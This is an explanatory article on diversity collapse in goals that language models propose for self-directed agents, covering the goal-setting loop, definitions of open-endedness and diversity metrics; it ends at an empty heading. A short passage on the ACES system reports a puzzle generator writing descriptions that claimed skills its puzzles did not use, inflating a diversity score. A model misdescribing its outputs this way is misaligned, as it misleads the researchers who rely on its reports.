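# Collapse of diversity in goals proposed by language models

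## How language models set goals for agents, and what collapse means

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated house or a set of office apps, to bring about a result. Usually a person writes a task and a test of success, and the agent learns by trying to pass the test. Some agents start with an environment but no task, and a separate component, the goal generator, proposes a series of goals for them. A goal is a described outcome with some way to check whether the agent achieved it. Since about 2023, the goal generator has often been a large language model. Several studies of such systems report that the goals are narrow, either because the same few ideas recur or because the ideas are obvious. This is usually called "collapse of diversity", a term that covers several different faults.

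Researchers call agents that set their own goals autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the word to agents that generate both their goals and the learning signals (rewards or corrections) they use to improve.

Agents that set their own goals are meant to learn a broad range of skills. A designer can state the goal of a chess program in one line, but can't do the same for an agent that must cope with requests nobody has written yet. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) takes people as its model, because they learn much of what they can do by inventing and practising goals unrelated to survival, from building Lego towers to photography. The most ambitious projects aim at open-ended systems, which would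 keep producing things that are both new and learnable indefinitely.

An agent does not start exploring just because it has no set task, so something has to supply its goals. In one example from *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model trained only on set tasks was given 50 steps in a simulated bedroom and told to explore it with no goal. It output "done" at the first step.

People can write goals by hand, but this is slow and the list runs out. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) estimates that each task takes hours, because somebody has to write the instructions and the checking code and then test both. Its automated pipeline used a language model to make 1,040 task environments for $80. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi and Garg, 2026), which calls environments "the bottleneck for self-improving agents", generated 3,255 verified command-line tasks with no human annotation. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues,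 2026) points out that most environments have no curated set of training tasks. A handwritten list also can't adapt to the agent's situation. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft agent did worse with a handmade sequence of tasks than with tasks a language model chose to suit its current state.

Random goals are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, but most of them are useless. Pairing verbs with nouns at random in a kitchen can produce "open the parsley" or "slice the fridge". In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) note that most tasks drawn at random from a large space are impossible, or at least too hard for the agent at that point. When Wang and colleagues replaced their model's proposals with a random sequence, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. They attribute the drop to hard tasks arriving before the easier ones that prepare for them.

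Rewarding novelty does not solve this either. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house, though none of these new arrangements is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware.

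Language models seemed a promising source of goals because the text they learn from is full of what people find possible and worth doing. Du and colleagues wanted goals that were diverse, sensible (chopping a tree rather than drinking it) and suited to the situation (chopping a tree only when one is in view). They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. About 65% of the suggestions from Codex, an early OpenAI model, were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. Another 13.6% did not suit the situation, and 16.4% went against common sense.

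Colas and colleagues call their language model a crude model of human interests. Whatever steers such a model away from nonsensical goals like drinking trees also steers it towards things people have already written about many times, and this causes much of the later trouble.

### One cycle of the loop

Most of these systems run some version of the same loop. This section illustrates it with a kitchen simplified from CookingWorld, the text-only game in which Colas and colleagues placed their agent. The kitchen contains a fridge, an oven, dining chairs, a knife, a toaster, potatoes, apples and parsley. The agent reads a description of the room and picks text commands such as "open the fridge". After 25 commands, the episode ends and the room resets.

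The cycle begins with a prompt that describes the room to the language model and lists some earlier goals with their outcomes, such as "slice the yellow potato: done" and "roast the red apple: failed". The goal archive is the stored record of goals already proposed, solved or failed. In *Voyager*, the prompt to GPT-4 covers the agent's inventory, health and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the completed and failed tasks. It also contains an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard yet.

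The model replies with the goal "slice a potato and fry it". Some systems require more than a one-sentence goal. In *Daedalus*, which works in app and customer-service environments, the component that proposes a task also writes explicit conditions for success and completes the task itself beforehand to confirm that it is feasible.

The agent then takes the knife, slices the potato and looks for a way to fry it. Systems differ a good deal in what they learn from such an attempt and where they store it. Voyager's language model writes a short program for each task and revises it after errors; after four failed rounds, the system requests a different task. In *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, the agent trains on recordings of its own play in three-dimensional games. *Daedalus* does not change its models' weights. It stores short written advice, which it accepts only if an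 agent that had failed a task then succeeds three times in a row with the advice in its prompt.

After the agent attempts a goal, the system has to check whether it succeeded. A few lines of code can check whether a potato is fried. "Tidy up the kitchen" is harder to check, and if the goals can be anything at all, nobody can write the checks in advance. So a second call to a language model usually judges success from a record of the attempt. SIMA 2 uses Google's Gemini to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 and counts 50 or more as success. These judges make mistakes. Compared with human labels on 100 attempts, the judge that Colas and colleagues used missed 9% of real successes and counted 9% of real failures as successes.

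Last, the system stores the goal and its outcome in the archive, and the next prompt can include them. If "slice a potato and fry it" is marked as done, the model might next propose "serve a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair".

In many of these systems, the goal generator's weights do not change during the run, so its proposals can vary only because the prompt changes or because sampling is random. In Voyager, Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to only 0.1 for goal proposals and to zero everywhere else. Most of the variety in Voyager's goals presumably came from the changing state of the game and the growing list of past tasks.

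### Embeddings, post-training and mode collapse

"Fry a potato" and "cook some potato in a pan" are nearly the same goal in different words, so counting distinct sentences would overstate the variety. Embeddings can be used to detect such similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The two potato goals would score high with each other and lower with "hide the knife in the fridge". Du and colleagues used embeddings to reward their agent whenever a description of what it had just done came close enough to the goal. Voyager uses them to look up the five stored skills most relevant to a new task.

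In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often on problems with checkable solutions. Nearly every assistant that an engineer might use to generate goals has gone through some post-training.

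Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers although many others would be acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.) In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. On a plot of the embeddings, the answers formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The wording can still vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the loss as semantic, meaning that outputs lose variety in meaning more than in wording.

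Model collapse is a different problem, in which models lose diversity because developers train them on model-written text. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) treats it separately from the similarity between finished models. A fixed generator cannot undergo model collapse during a run, even if its goals become dull.

### Four things called collapse

Applied to goals, the word "collapse" has at least four meanings.

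Repetition within a run means that the generator proposes the same goal more than once, sometimes in different words. Some repetition is useful, since an agent may need many attempts to master a goal. It is a fault when the agent has already mastered the goal or cannot master it.

Convergence means that separate runs, or different models, arrive at the same goals. One run's archive can't show this because it records only that run. Jiang and colleagues' "intra-model repetition" is also convergence, despite its name, because they compared separate answers to one prompt and no answer depended on the others. Their second category, "inter-model homogeneity", is convergence across models.

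Goals are generic when they would fit any environment. "Explore the surroundings" suits a kitchen as well as a garage. The model that quit the bedroom after one step then described the place as "navigable between locations", which is true of almost any building. A quick test for genericity is whether someone who has not seen the room can tell from the list of goals what sort of room it is.

Familiarity means that the goals are common in the model's training data. A goal that thousands of recipe pages describe is familiar in this sense, even if it is new to the agent and to the run.

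These four often arrive together, which makes them easy to confuse. The invented lists below, all for the same kitchen, show each one alone.

| Fault | Goals in one run | Goals in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Balance a potato on the toaster. Rest a potato on top of the toaster. Get a potato to stay on the toaster. | Hide the parsley in the oven. Conceal the parsley in the oven. Put the parsley in the oven, out of sight. |
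| Convergence | Balance a potato on the toaster. Hide the parsley in the oven. Give each apple its own dining chair. | Balance a potato on the toaster. Hide the parsley in the oven. Give each apple its own dining chair. |
| Genericity | Touch the largest object with the smallest. Visit every reachable spot in reverse alphabetical order. | Swap two objects, then swap them back. Pick up something whose name has five letters. |
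| Familiarity | Fry a potato. Put the knife in the drawer. Chop the parsley. | Roast an apple. Close the fridge. Clear the counter. |

Each repetitive run has only one idea, but that idea is unusual, specific to this kitchen, and different in the two runs. In the convergent pair, either list would look inventive to someone who had not seen the other. The generic goals are so unusual that probably few people have written them down, but none of them mentions a kitchen. The familiar goals never repeat, differ between the runs, and are specific to a kitchen, but anyone who has cooked could have written them.

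Repeated tasks and tasks typical of training data can also have different causes. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw both in an agent that chose its own work. They traced some of the repeats to the agent's failure to record what it had finished. Better notes might prevent those repeats, but they would not make the agent's tasks less typical of training data.

### What narrow goals cost

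An agent in this loop practises what the generator proposes and little else. This helped SIMA 2 in the survival game ASKA, where the agent at first struggled with a crafting menu unlike those in its training games. A Gemini model with access to the agent's scores proposed the tasks and concentrated on that weakness, and the agent eventually acquired the skill. The improvement was partly due to a human instruction, because the SIMA Team had told Gemini to favour skills that advance the game. The same dependence can work against the agent. If every goal in the kitchen is a recipe, the agent may get very good at cooking potatoes but never learn what is in the cupboard. Such gaps can also grow in systems like Voyager, which build new skills from stored ones, because they can't build on a skill that was never proposed.

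Narrow goals also waste computation. One run of 10,000 episodes in CookingWorld cost Colas and colleagues about $240 in language-model fees at 2023 prices. They estimated that a run long enough to train an agent that copes with complex environments would cost about $22,400. An episode costs the same even if the agent mastered its goal long ago. Convergence wastes more money, because ten parallel runs that settle on the same goals cost ten times as much as one run but produce roughly the same variety.

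How much the other two faults matter depends on what the system is for. An agent given generic goals doesn't learn what is particular to its surroundings, which is a problem if it has to work there. Familiar goals may be just right for a household robot, since its owners mostly want familiar things done, but they are a serious failing in a system meant to come up with something nobody has thought of.

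## What open-endedness requires of a goal generator

Judging whether a goal generator could keep an open-ended system going requires a definition of "open-ended", a term researchers used for a long time without defining it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a system is open-ended for a given observer when the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer, using both words in a technical sense.

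### Novelty and learnability

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, which could be goals, aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent. After seeing $t$ artifacts, an observer $O$ has a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ for predicting later ones. A loss function $\ell(\hat{X}_t, X_T)$ measures the model's error in predicting a later artifact $X_T$. Hughes and colleagues shorten this to $\ell(t,T)$. *ROTATE* (2025), which applies the definition to training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, describes $t$ as how far the observer has watched and $T$ as the artifact to be predicted. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over randomness in the artifacts. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also averages over randomness in the observer.

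The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is". If the observer's model is frozen at any time $t$, then for every later artifact $T$ there must be a still later artifact $T'$ that the frozen model predicts worse than $T$. The artifact right after $T$ can be easier to predict, as long as a harder one eventually follows.

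The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This time the artifact stays the same and the history grows. An observer who has watched until $t'$ must predict artifact $T$ better than one who stopped at the earlier time $t$. This requires every extra artifact to improve the prediction, so Hughes and colleagues also suggest a looser version, in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to worsen it.

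"Learnable" here describes a sequence of goals, whereas people who design training tasks usually use the word for a goal that is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the moment. A sequence could be learnable in the first sense, becoming steadily easier to predict, even if the agent could achieve none of its goals.

The paper's informal example of an open-ended system is a research lab whose publications are read by a student at another lab. Given only what the student knew at the start, some later publication is always more surprising than the ones before it, but reading the earlier publications makes later ones less surprising.

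Two examples of noisy televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first television shows uniform random noise. An observer can gradually learn the statistics of the noise, so the output is learnable, but once the observer knows them there is nothing more to learn, and the output is no longer novel. On the second television, somebody keeps switching the noise to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but past distributions contain no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the observer predict it, and the output is not learnable.

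### Why independent draws fail

If the artifacts are the goals themselves, and a language model with fixed weights receives the same prompt every time, then each goal is an independent draw from one probability distribution, $p$. Such a generator fails the novelty condition, and the proof is short.

Fix a time $t$. The observer's model depends on the first $t$ goals and nothing later. Any later goal, number $T$, is independent of those first goals, and its distribution is $p$ whatever $T$ happens to be. From the frozen observer's point of view, then, goal $t+1$ and goal $t+1{,}000$ are statistically the same. The expected loss is therefore a single number, $L(t)$, for all of them:

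$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = L(t)\quad\text{for every } T>t.$$

Novelty would require some later $T'$ with a larger expected loss, which would mean $L(t) > L(t)$, and that is impossible. (The argument assumes that the observer makes the same forecast for every future goal, which is reasonable when the order carries no information.)

Suppose the generator proposes "fry a potato" 70% of the time and "hide the knife in the fridge" the other 30%. After ten goals, an observer estimates the chances at 60% and 40%. If the observer keeps that estimate, its expected logarithmic loss is 0.91 bits on both the eleventh goal and the thousandth. If it instead updates the estimate as it sees more goals, the estimate approaches 70% and 30% and the expected loss falls to 0.88 bits. These goals are learnable but not novel, like the television with uniform noise.

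Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Developers typically train these models on a fixed dataset. The distribution of that data must be learnable, since the model learned it, so an observer able to model the same data eventually stops being surprised. This argument applies after the observer has finished learning, but if goals are drawn independently, the condition already fails at the second goal.

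The proof also holds however varied $p$ is, so a generator can be very diverse without being open-ended. It could have infinitely many goals, all of them strange, and never repeat one. Raising the temperature or switching to a more imaginative model replaces $p$ with a broader distribution, but the same proof applies.

The proof covers only the sequence of goals, but in several of Hughes and colleagues' examples the artifacts are successive versions of an agent. An agent that practises independently drawn goals still changes as it learns, and its behaviour may keep surprising people for some time. The proof also assumes that the generator's prompt never changes, while most systems in this field change the prompt at every step.

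### What an archive changes

When the prompt includes the goal archive, the generator draws goal $T$ from a distribution that depends on the archive so far, $p(\cdot \mid A_{T-1})$. Although the weights are the same as before, this distribution can change as the archive grows, so the expected loss can differ from one later goal to the next and the proof no longer works. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a model's dependence on context "breaks the logic" of their argument. They think a model could in principle use its context to recombine ideas endlessly, provided that something outside the model checks whether the results are valid.

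The text-game agent of Colas and colleagues uses a simple version of such recombination. Its generator combines goals the agent has mastered into sequences, which become new, more abstract goals. The number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of mastered goals. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* places language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, and a generator with an archive seems to belong roughly there too.

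Losing a proof of failure is not the same as having a proof of success. The model may ignore the archive, in which case its draws are independent again for all practical purposes. It may also imitate the archive, so that a list of twenty recipes leads to a twenty-first. And a model can only read so much text at once. When the archive outgrows the prompt, the generator sees a selection from it, and whatever the selection leaves out can no longer influence the next goal. (The "invisible leash" argument, that a generator conditioned on its own output stays near what it already found likely, is a stronger claim, and nothing in the definition implies it.)

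An archive cannot help once a goal generator has no new goals left. The simplest proof is in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* by Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), which defines a process as open-ended for an observer if, after any moment, it will eventually produce something that observer considers new. Each new item adds at least one to the count of distinct items, so the count must grow without limit, which is impossible with a finite set of goals.

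The finite case is slightly less tidy under the inequalities of Hughes and colleagues. If the generator works through its goals in a set order, it eventually reaches the remaining goal that most surprises the frozen observer, and no later goal can surprise that observer more. If the generator is random, its mix of goals could drift so that the expected loss keeps rising. But as long as the observer gives every goal a nonzero probability, the expected loss can't exceed the loss on the most surprising goal, so the increases must shrink towards zero.

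In practice, a goal generator will probably run out of distinct outcomes in its environment long before it runs out of sentences to describe them. Twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{94}$ different strings, though most are nonsense and many of the rest are rewordings. A kitchen with a fridge, a toaster and some vegetables has a limited number of outcomes worth telling apart.

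Hughes and colleagues illustrate this kind of limit with AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. The training procedure favoured the tasks the agent could learn most from, and for a while the agent kept acquiring skills that a human observer would not have predicted. The novelty began to level off after about a month of training, despite the huge task space and the selection of tasks to suit the agent. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, and call AdA "finitely" open-ended.

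Researchers can observe a system only for a limited time, so they have to extrapolate to judge whether it is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of distinct goals an agent has discovered or mastered against time. They would call the agent open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it flattens towards a constant. Over a short run, a slow logarithmic rise looks much like a curve that is about to flatten. This uncertainty applies to any claim of continued innovation, including the one for OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI that writes its environments as code.

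### New to whom?

Both inequalities depend on an observer's predictions, so the same goals can satisfy them for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't make sense of the designs, so it finds them novel but not learnable. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable. An alien who already understands aerospace far better than any human does can analyse the designs easily and finds nothing new in them.

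In the game of Go, for example, an observer who already knew perfect play would never find anything new in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. An average human player finds plenty that is new, but at some point can no longer learn from it.

A goal generator has at least two plausible observers, the agent and the people who built it. "Fry a potato" is stale to any person, but it may be the most informative goal available to an agent that has never used the oven. A run can therefore look dull to its designers while the agent is still learning a great deal. Conversely, a person may enjoy the variety in a list of goals that all exercise one skill the agent mastered long ago.

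The observer also decides what counts as a difference. The definition represents the observer's interests only through the loss function, because the observer tries to learn about the features that affect the loss. "Cook some potato in a pan" would count as new after "fry a potato" if the loss were sensitive to wording, but not if it were based on the final state of the kitchen. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could make anything look open-ended by discarding the system's artifacts and inventing better ones.

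Limited memory also matters. A person who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order may find them both novel and learnable for years. Eventually they start to forget the early articles, and having read more no longer helps them learn from new ones. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

A system that satisfies its observer may still leave large gaps. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. These weaknesses had remained through years of ever stronger play, so Hughes and colleagues warn that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. Similarly, a goal generator in the kitchen could propose ever more elaborate and surprising recipes, each building on the last, and never send the agent to look in the cupboard.

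### Goals that make other goals possible

The definition of Sigaud and colleagues is easier to satisfy than that of Hughes and colleagues, because it leaves "new" entirely to the observer. Sigaud and colleagues point out that it admits some trivial cases. An agent whose goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3 and so on never runs out of distinct goals, and neither does a robot that aims for ever higher speeds, each a little closer to its maximum. A sufficiently naive observer would also accept white noise, since no two frames are alike. The inequalities of Hughes and colleagues exclude the noise. They also exclude the counting if the observer can learn, because an observer who has noticed the rule can predict every later goal.

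Sigaud and colleagues suggest two remedies. Observers could accept only what is "interestingly new", or the system could be required to invent new spaces of goals as well as new goals within one space. Moving from "count to 12" to "count to 13" stays within a space, while moving from counting to sorting opens a new one. They also observe that autonomy doesn't guarantee open-endedness, because agents that set their own goals can still draw them from the same limited set forever.

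An older account, from research on artificial life, concerns the mechanism. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any endlessly inventive evolutionary process must meet:

1. Individuals must pass some nontrivial test, the minimal criterion, before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of passing that test.
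3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may cap their size or complexity.

The second condition matters most for goal generators. Giraffes could not have evolved before trees, and no planner had to think of giraffes when trees appeared. Soros and Stanley argue that a human designer could never write an endless sequence of tasks, so the process itself has to extend the sequence.

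Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world in which each coloured creature must find a spot that matches its own colours before it can reproduce. Successful creatures stay where they settle, so their bodies become new spots for others. In the control runs, the creatures could not sense each other, so they could match only the original background. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures in the normal runs had spread and diversified, while those in the control runs had stagnated. Diversity, measured as the variance in the creatures' paths, was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the control runs in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in another. With five runs of each version per world, this is decent evidence that the second condition matters in Chromaria. It does not establish that all four conditions are necessary everywhere, which Soros and Stanley present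 as a hypothesis.

By this standard, the text-game kitchen is a poor setting. The room resets after every episode, so nothing the agent cooks or moves can make a goal possible in a later episode. Only the agent's skills and the archive carry over. Minecraft is better because a pickaxe made for one goal makes new mining goals possible.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that novelty and learnability, as earlier definitions use them, do not show that an agent is improving. They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given average reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which this amount grows in proportion to time. Sigaud and colleagues had listed as the main limitation of their own definition that it did not require progress.

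So far the new definition covers only bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and receives an uncertain reward. Under this definition, a bandit with infinitely many options and independent rewards is not open-ended, because the useful information grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy suggest that the options are too unrelated to one another.

They also construct an open-ended bandit in which each action combines any finite number of components from an infinite list. An agent that only ever considers the first $M$ components soon reaches a ceiling. A standard algorithm that considers all of them at once does arbitrarily badly, because most components are harmful and it tries too many. An agent that gradually widens the set it considers can succeed. This setting is very different from a language model proposing kitchen goals, but the result agrees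 with those from Chromaria. A stream of unrelated new goals is probably not enough, and the set of goals should widen at a pace the agent can follow.

### Human relevance and novelty

Novelty to the observer matters in all these definitions, but designers started using language models largely for their knowledge of human life. Colas and colleagues used one as a substitute for humans because their agent learned too slowly to keep asking people. Hughes and colleagues also value this guidance, and warn that without direction a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might spend its time on obscure theorems and useless molecules.

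A generator confined to goals people already find worthwhile will eventually stop producing anything new to them. AlphaGo impressed experts with moves that human professionals would have been very unlikely to play. A filter that kept only moves typical of professionals would have rejected them.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, provide the classic argument for putting novelty first. An objective rewards whatever looks closer to the target, but the steps that lead there may look like steps away from it. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, for instance, one has to push one's fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the target and rewards an individual for behaving differently from the current population and from an archive of earlier discoveries. The score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours:

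$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $x$ is the new behaviour, $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the designer chooses. A high score means that the search has rarely been anywhere similar.

Lehman and Stanley compared the two approaches on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the exit. When evolution rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, it solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for random selection. When it rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, which is called novelty search, it solved the maze in 39 of 40. But novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when they compared robots only by distance from the exit, because places far apart in the maze could then count as the same.

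If the same reasoning holds for goals, a generator that prefers whatever looks most worthwhile to people may discard odd goals that would have led to something useful. But another result in the same paper supports the other side. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search did no better, with 2 of 100. Robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space without learning anything about mazes, which is the same problem as with the agent that endlessly rearranges furniture.

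Requiring goals to be relevant to humans could keep the search out of regions where novelty is easy to find but useless, as the outer walls did in the maze. Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion suggests how to do this without bringing back an objective, because it sets a threshold and doesn't rank the candidates that meet it. A judge of interestingness used in this way would reject "rotate the fork by one more degree" but would not prefer "fry a potato" to "balance a potato on the toaster". Maze experiments can't show whether language models can apply such a threshold without favouring familiar goals again, so this needs to be tested with language models.

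How soon the conflict appears depends on the observer. An agent that starts with no knowledge could learn from familiar human goals for a very long time, because people have written down so many of them. But a human observer who wants to see something new would stop finding it in those goals almost immediately.

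## How the diversity of goals is measured

Studies that report narrow goals usually support the claim with a diversity score, a single number computed from a list of goals. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a collection can be diverse: variety (how many kinds of item it contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). Fifty recipes, each for a different vegetable, have plenty of variety but little disparity. Su and colleagues tested 21 scores based on embeddings and found none that responded to only one of the three, so one cannot tell from a drop in a score which kind of diversity has been lost.

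### Counting distinct goals

The simplest measure is the number of different goals on the list, but this can miss how unevenly a generator proposes them. In an invented example, generator A proposes each of 1,000 goals with equal probability. Generator B can propose the same 1,000 goals, but it splits half its probability evenly among 10 of them and the other half evenly among the remaining 990. Each of the 10 has a probability of 0.05, and each of the others has a probability of about 0.000505.

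If the proposals are independent draws, a goal with probability $p_i$ fails to appear in $n$ draws with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of distinct goals is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

After 500 draws, this gives

$$A:\quad 1{,}000\,(1-0.999^{500}) \approx 1{,}000 \times 0.394 = 394,$$

$$B:\quad 10\,(1-0.95^{500}) + 990\,(1-0.999495^{500}) \approx 10 + 221 = 231.$$

The number of distinct goals differs between the two generators here, but the difference shrinks as the run gets longer. After 10,000 draws, A has produced practically all 1,000 goals and B about 994, even though half of B's proposals still come from the same 10 goals.

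Counts also depend on what qualifies as a different goal. In the text-game kitchen, Colas and colleagues counted about 9,000 distinct descriptions of things their agent had achieved in 10,000 episodes. The kitchen contains 18 objects and allows 143 actions. Sequences of 25 actions can lead to thousands of outcomes, but some of the descriptions may be paraphrases. Despite the large total, the complex goals proposed by the goal generator all amounted to preparing a recipe.

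To compare runs, Colas and colleagues also counted the goals that only one run found. This is a direct test of whether runs converge on the same goals, though paraphrases can make a shared goal look unique.

### Effective numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem with forests in which nearly every tree is an oak but a hundred other species each have one tree. Their usual solution is a family of measures called Hill numbers, which Colas and colleagues borrowed for goals:

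$$D^q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of proposals that go to goal $i$, and the order $q$ controls how much rare goals matter. At order 0 every goal counts fully, however rare it is, so $D^0$ is the plain count. At order 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches a limit, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$D^1 = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

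The result is an effective number of goals, meaning the number of equally common, fully distinct goals that would give the same score. For generator A the entropy is $\ln 1{,}000$, so the effective number is 1,000. For generator B,

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1{,}980, \qquad D^1 = \sqrt{20 \times 1{,}980} \approx 199.$$

(The 20 is $1/0.05$ and the 1,980 is $990/0.5$.) At order 2, which gives common goals even more weight, B's effective number falls to about 40, while A's stays at 1,000. B's effective number is therefore 1,000, 199 or about 40 depending on the order, so an effective number is hard to interpret unless the study states the order.

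Effective numbers are also convenient for detecting convergence. They obey the replication principle listed in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), under which combining $n$ equally large collections that have the same distribution but share no species multiplies the score by $n$. Suppose ten runs of equal length each have an effective number of 50. The pooled list scores 500 if the runs share no goals, and 50 if they all propose the same goals in the same proportions. Pooling lists from a kitchen and a garage would similarly help expose generic goals, because those would appear on both lists.

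In practice, researchers see only a list of proposals and must estimate the shares from it. In 500 draws, most of the 1,000 goals never appear, so the estimated scores are far too low, at about 365 for A and 91 for B. A's estimated score is also only four times B's, when the true ratio is five. Researchers should therefore compare scores only between lists of the same length.

Computing a Hill number also requires sorting the goals into categories. Colas and colleagues sorted them by the stem of the first word, so "cut the apple" belongs to the category "cut". They acknowledge that this puts "grab" and "pick up" in different categories although the behaviour is the same. It also puts "put the knife in the drawer" and "put a potato on the toaster" in the same category, although they have little in common beyond the verb.

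A language model can assign more meaningful categories, though it makes mistakes. In *ACES* (2023), a system that invents programming puzzles, a model tags each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, from a list of 20, and the diversity score is the number of different skill combinations. On 60 hand-labelled puzzles, 71% of the model's tags were correct, and it found 75% of the hand-assigned tags. A worse problem in early versions was that the generator wrote simple puzzles whose descriptions listed rare skills the solutions did not need, and the labelling model tagged the puzzles with those skills. The system then used these puzzles as examples for later ones, which spread the false descriptions. The researchers reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without seeing which skills the generator had been asked to include.

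### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid categories altogether by working from the similarity between each pair of items. The user first chooses a similarity function, which must equal 1 for identical items. For $n$ goals, the pairwise similarities form an $n \times n$ table, the matrix $K$. Dividing it by $n$ and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ gives numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, provided the similarity function meets a technical condition (it must be positive semidefinite). They can therefore take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

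$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

If the goals "fry a potato" and "cook some potato in a pan" have a similarity of 0.9, and both have a similarity of 0 to "hide the knife in the fridge", the eigenvalues are $1.9/3$, $0.1/3$ and $1/3$. The score is then about 2.16, while a plain count would give 3. If the two potato goals were identical, the score would be 1.89. This is below 2 because one of the two distinct goals would be twice as common as the other.

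*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when different goals have a similarity of exactly zero, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the goals' shares. The Vendi score then equals the Hill number of order 1, so generators A and B again score 1,000 and 199.

Real embeddings rarely give similarities of zero, which makes the effective number harder to interpret. Goals for one kitchen all mention kitchen things, so even unrelated ones may have a cosine similarity well above zero. If 100 different goals all had a similarity of 0.5 with one another, their Vendi score would be about 19, the same as for 19 goals with nothing in common.

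The score also can't exceed $d$ if the similarity is the cosine between embeddings of $d$ numbers each, because at most $d$ eigenvalues can then differ from zero. The main embedding model that Su and colleagues used has 384 dimensions, so even a list of A's 1,000 goals couldn't score more than 384 with it. A Gaussian similarity function, which falls off smoothly with distance, removes this limit but needs far more data. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that Vendi scores with this function had not converged at the sample sizes researchers generally use, which are often below 10,000.

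### Distances between goals

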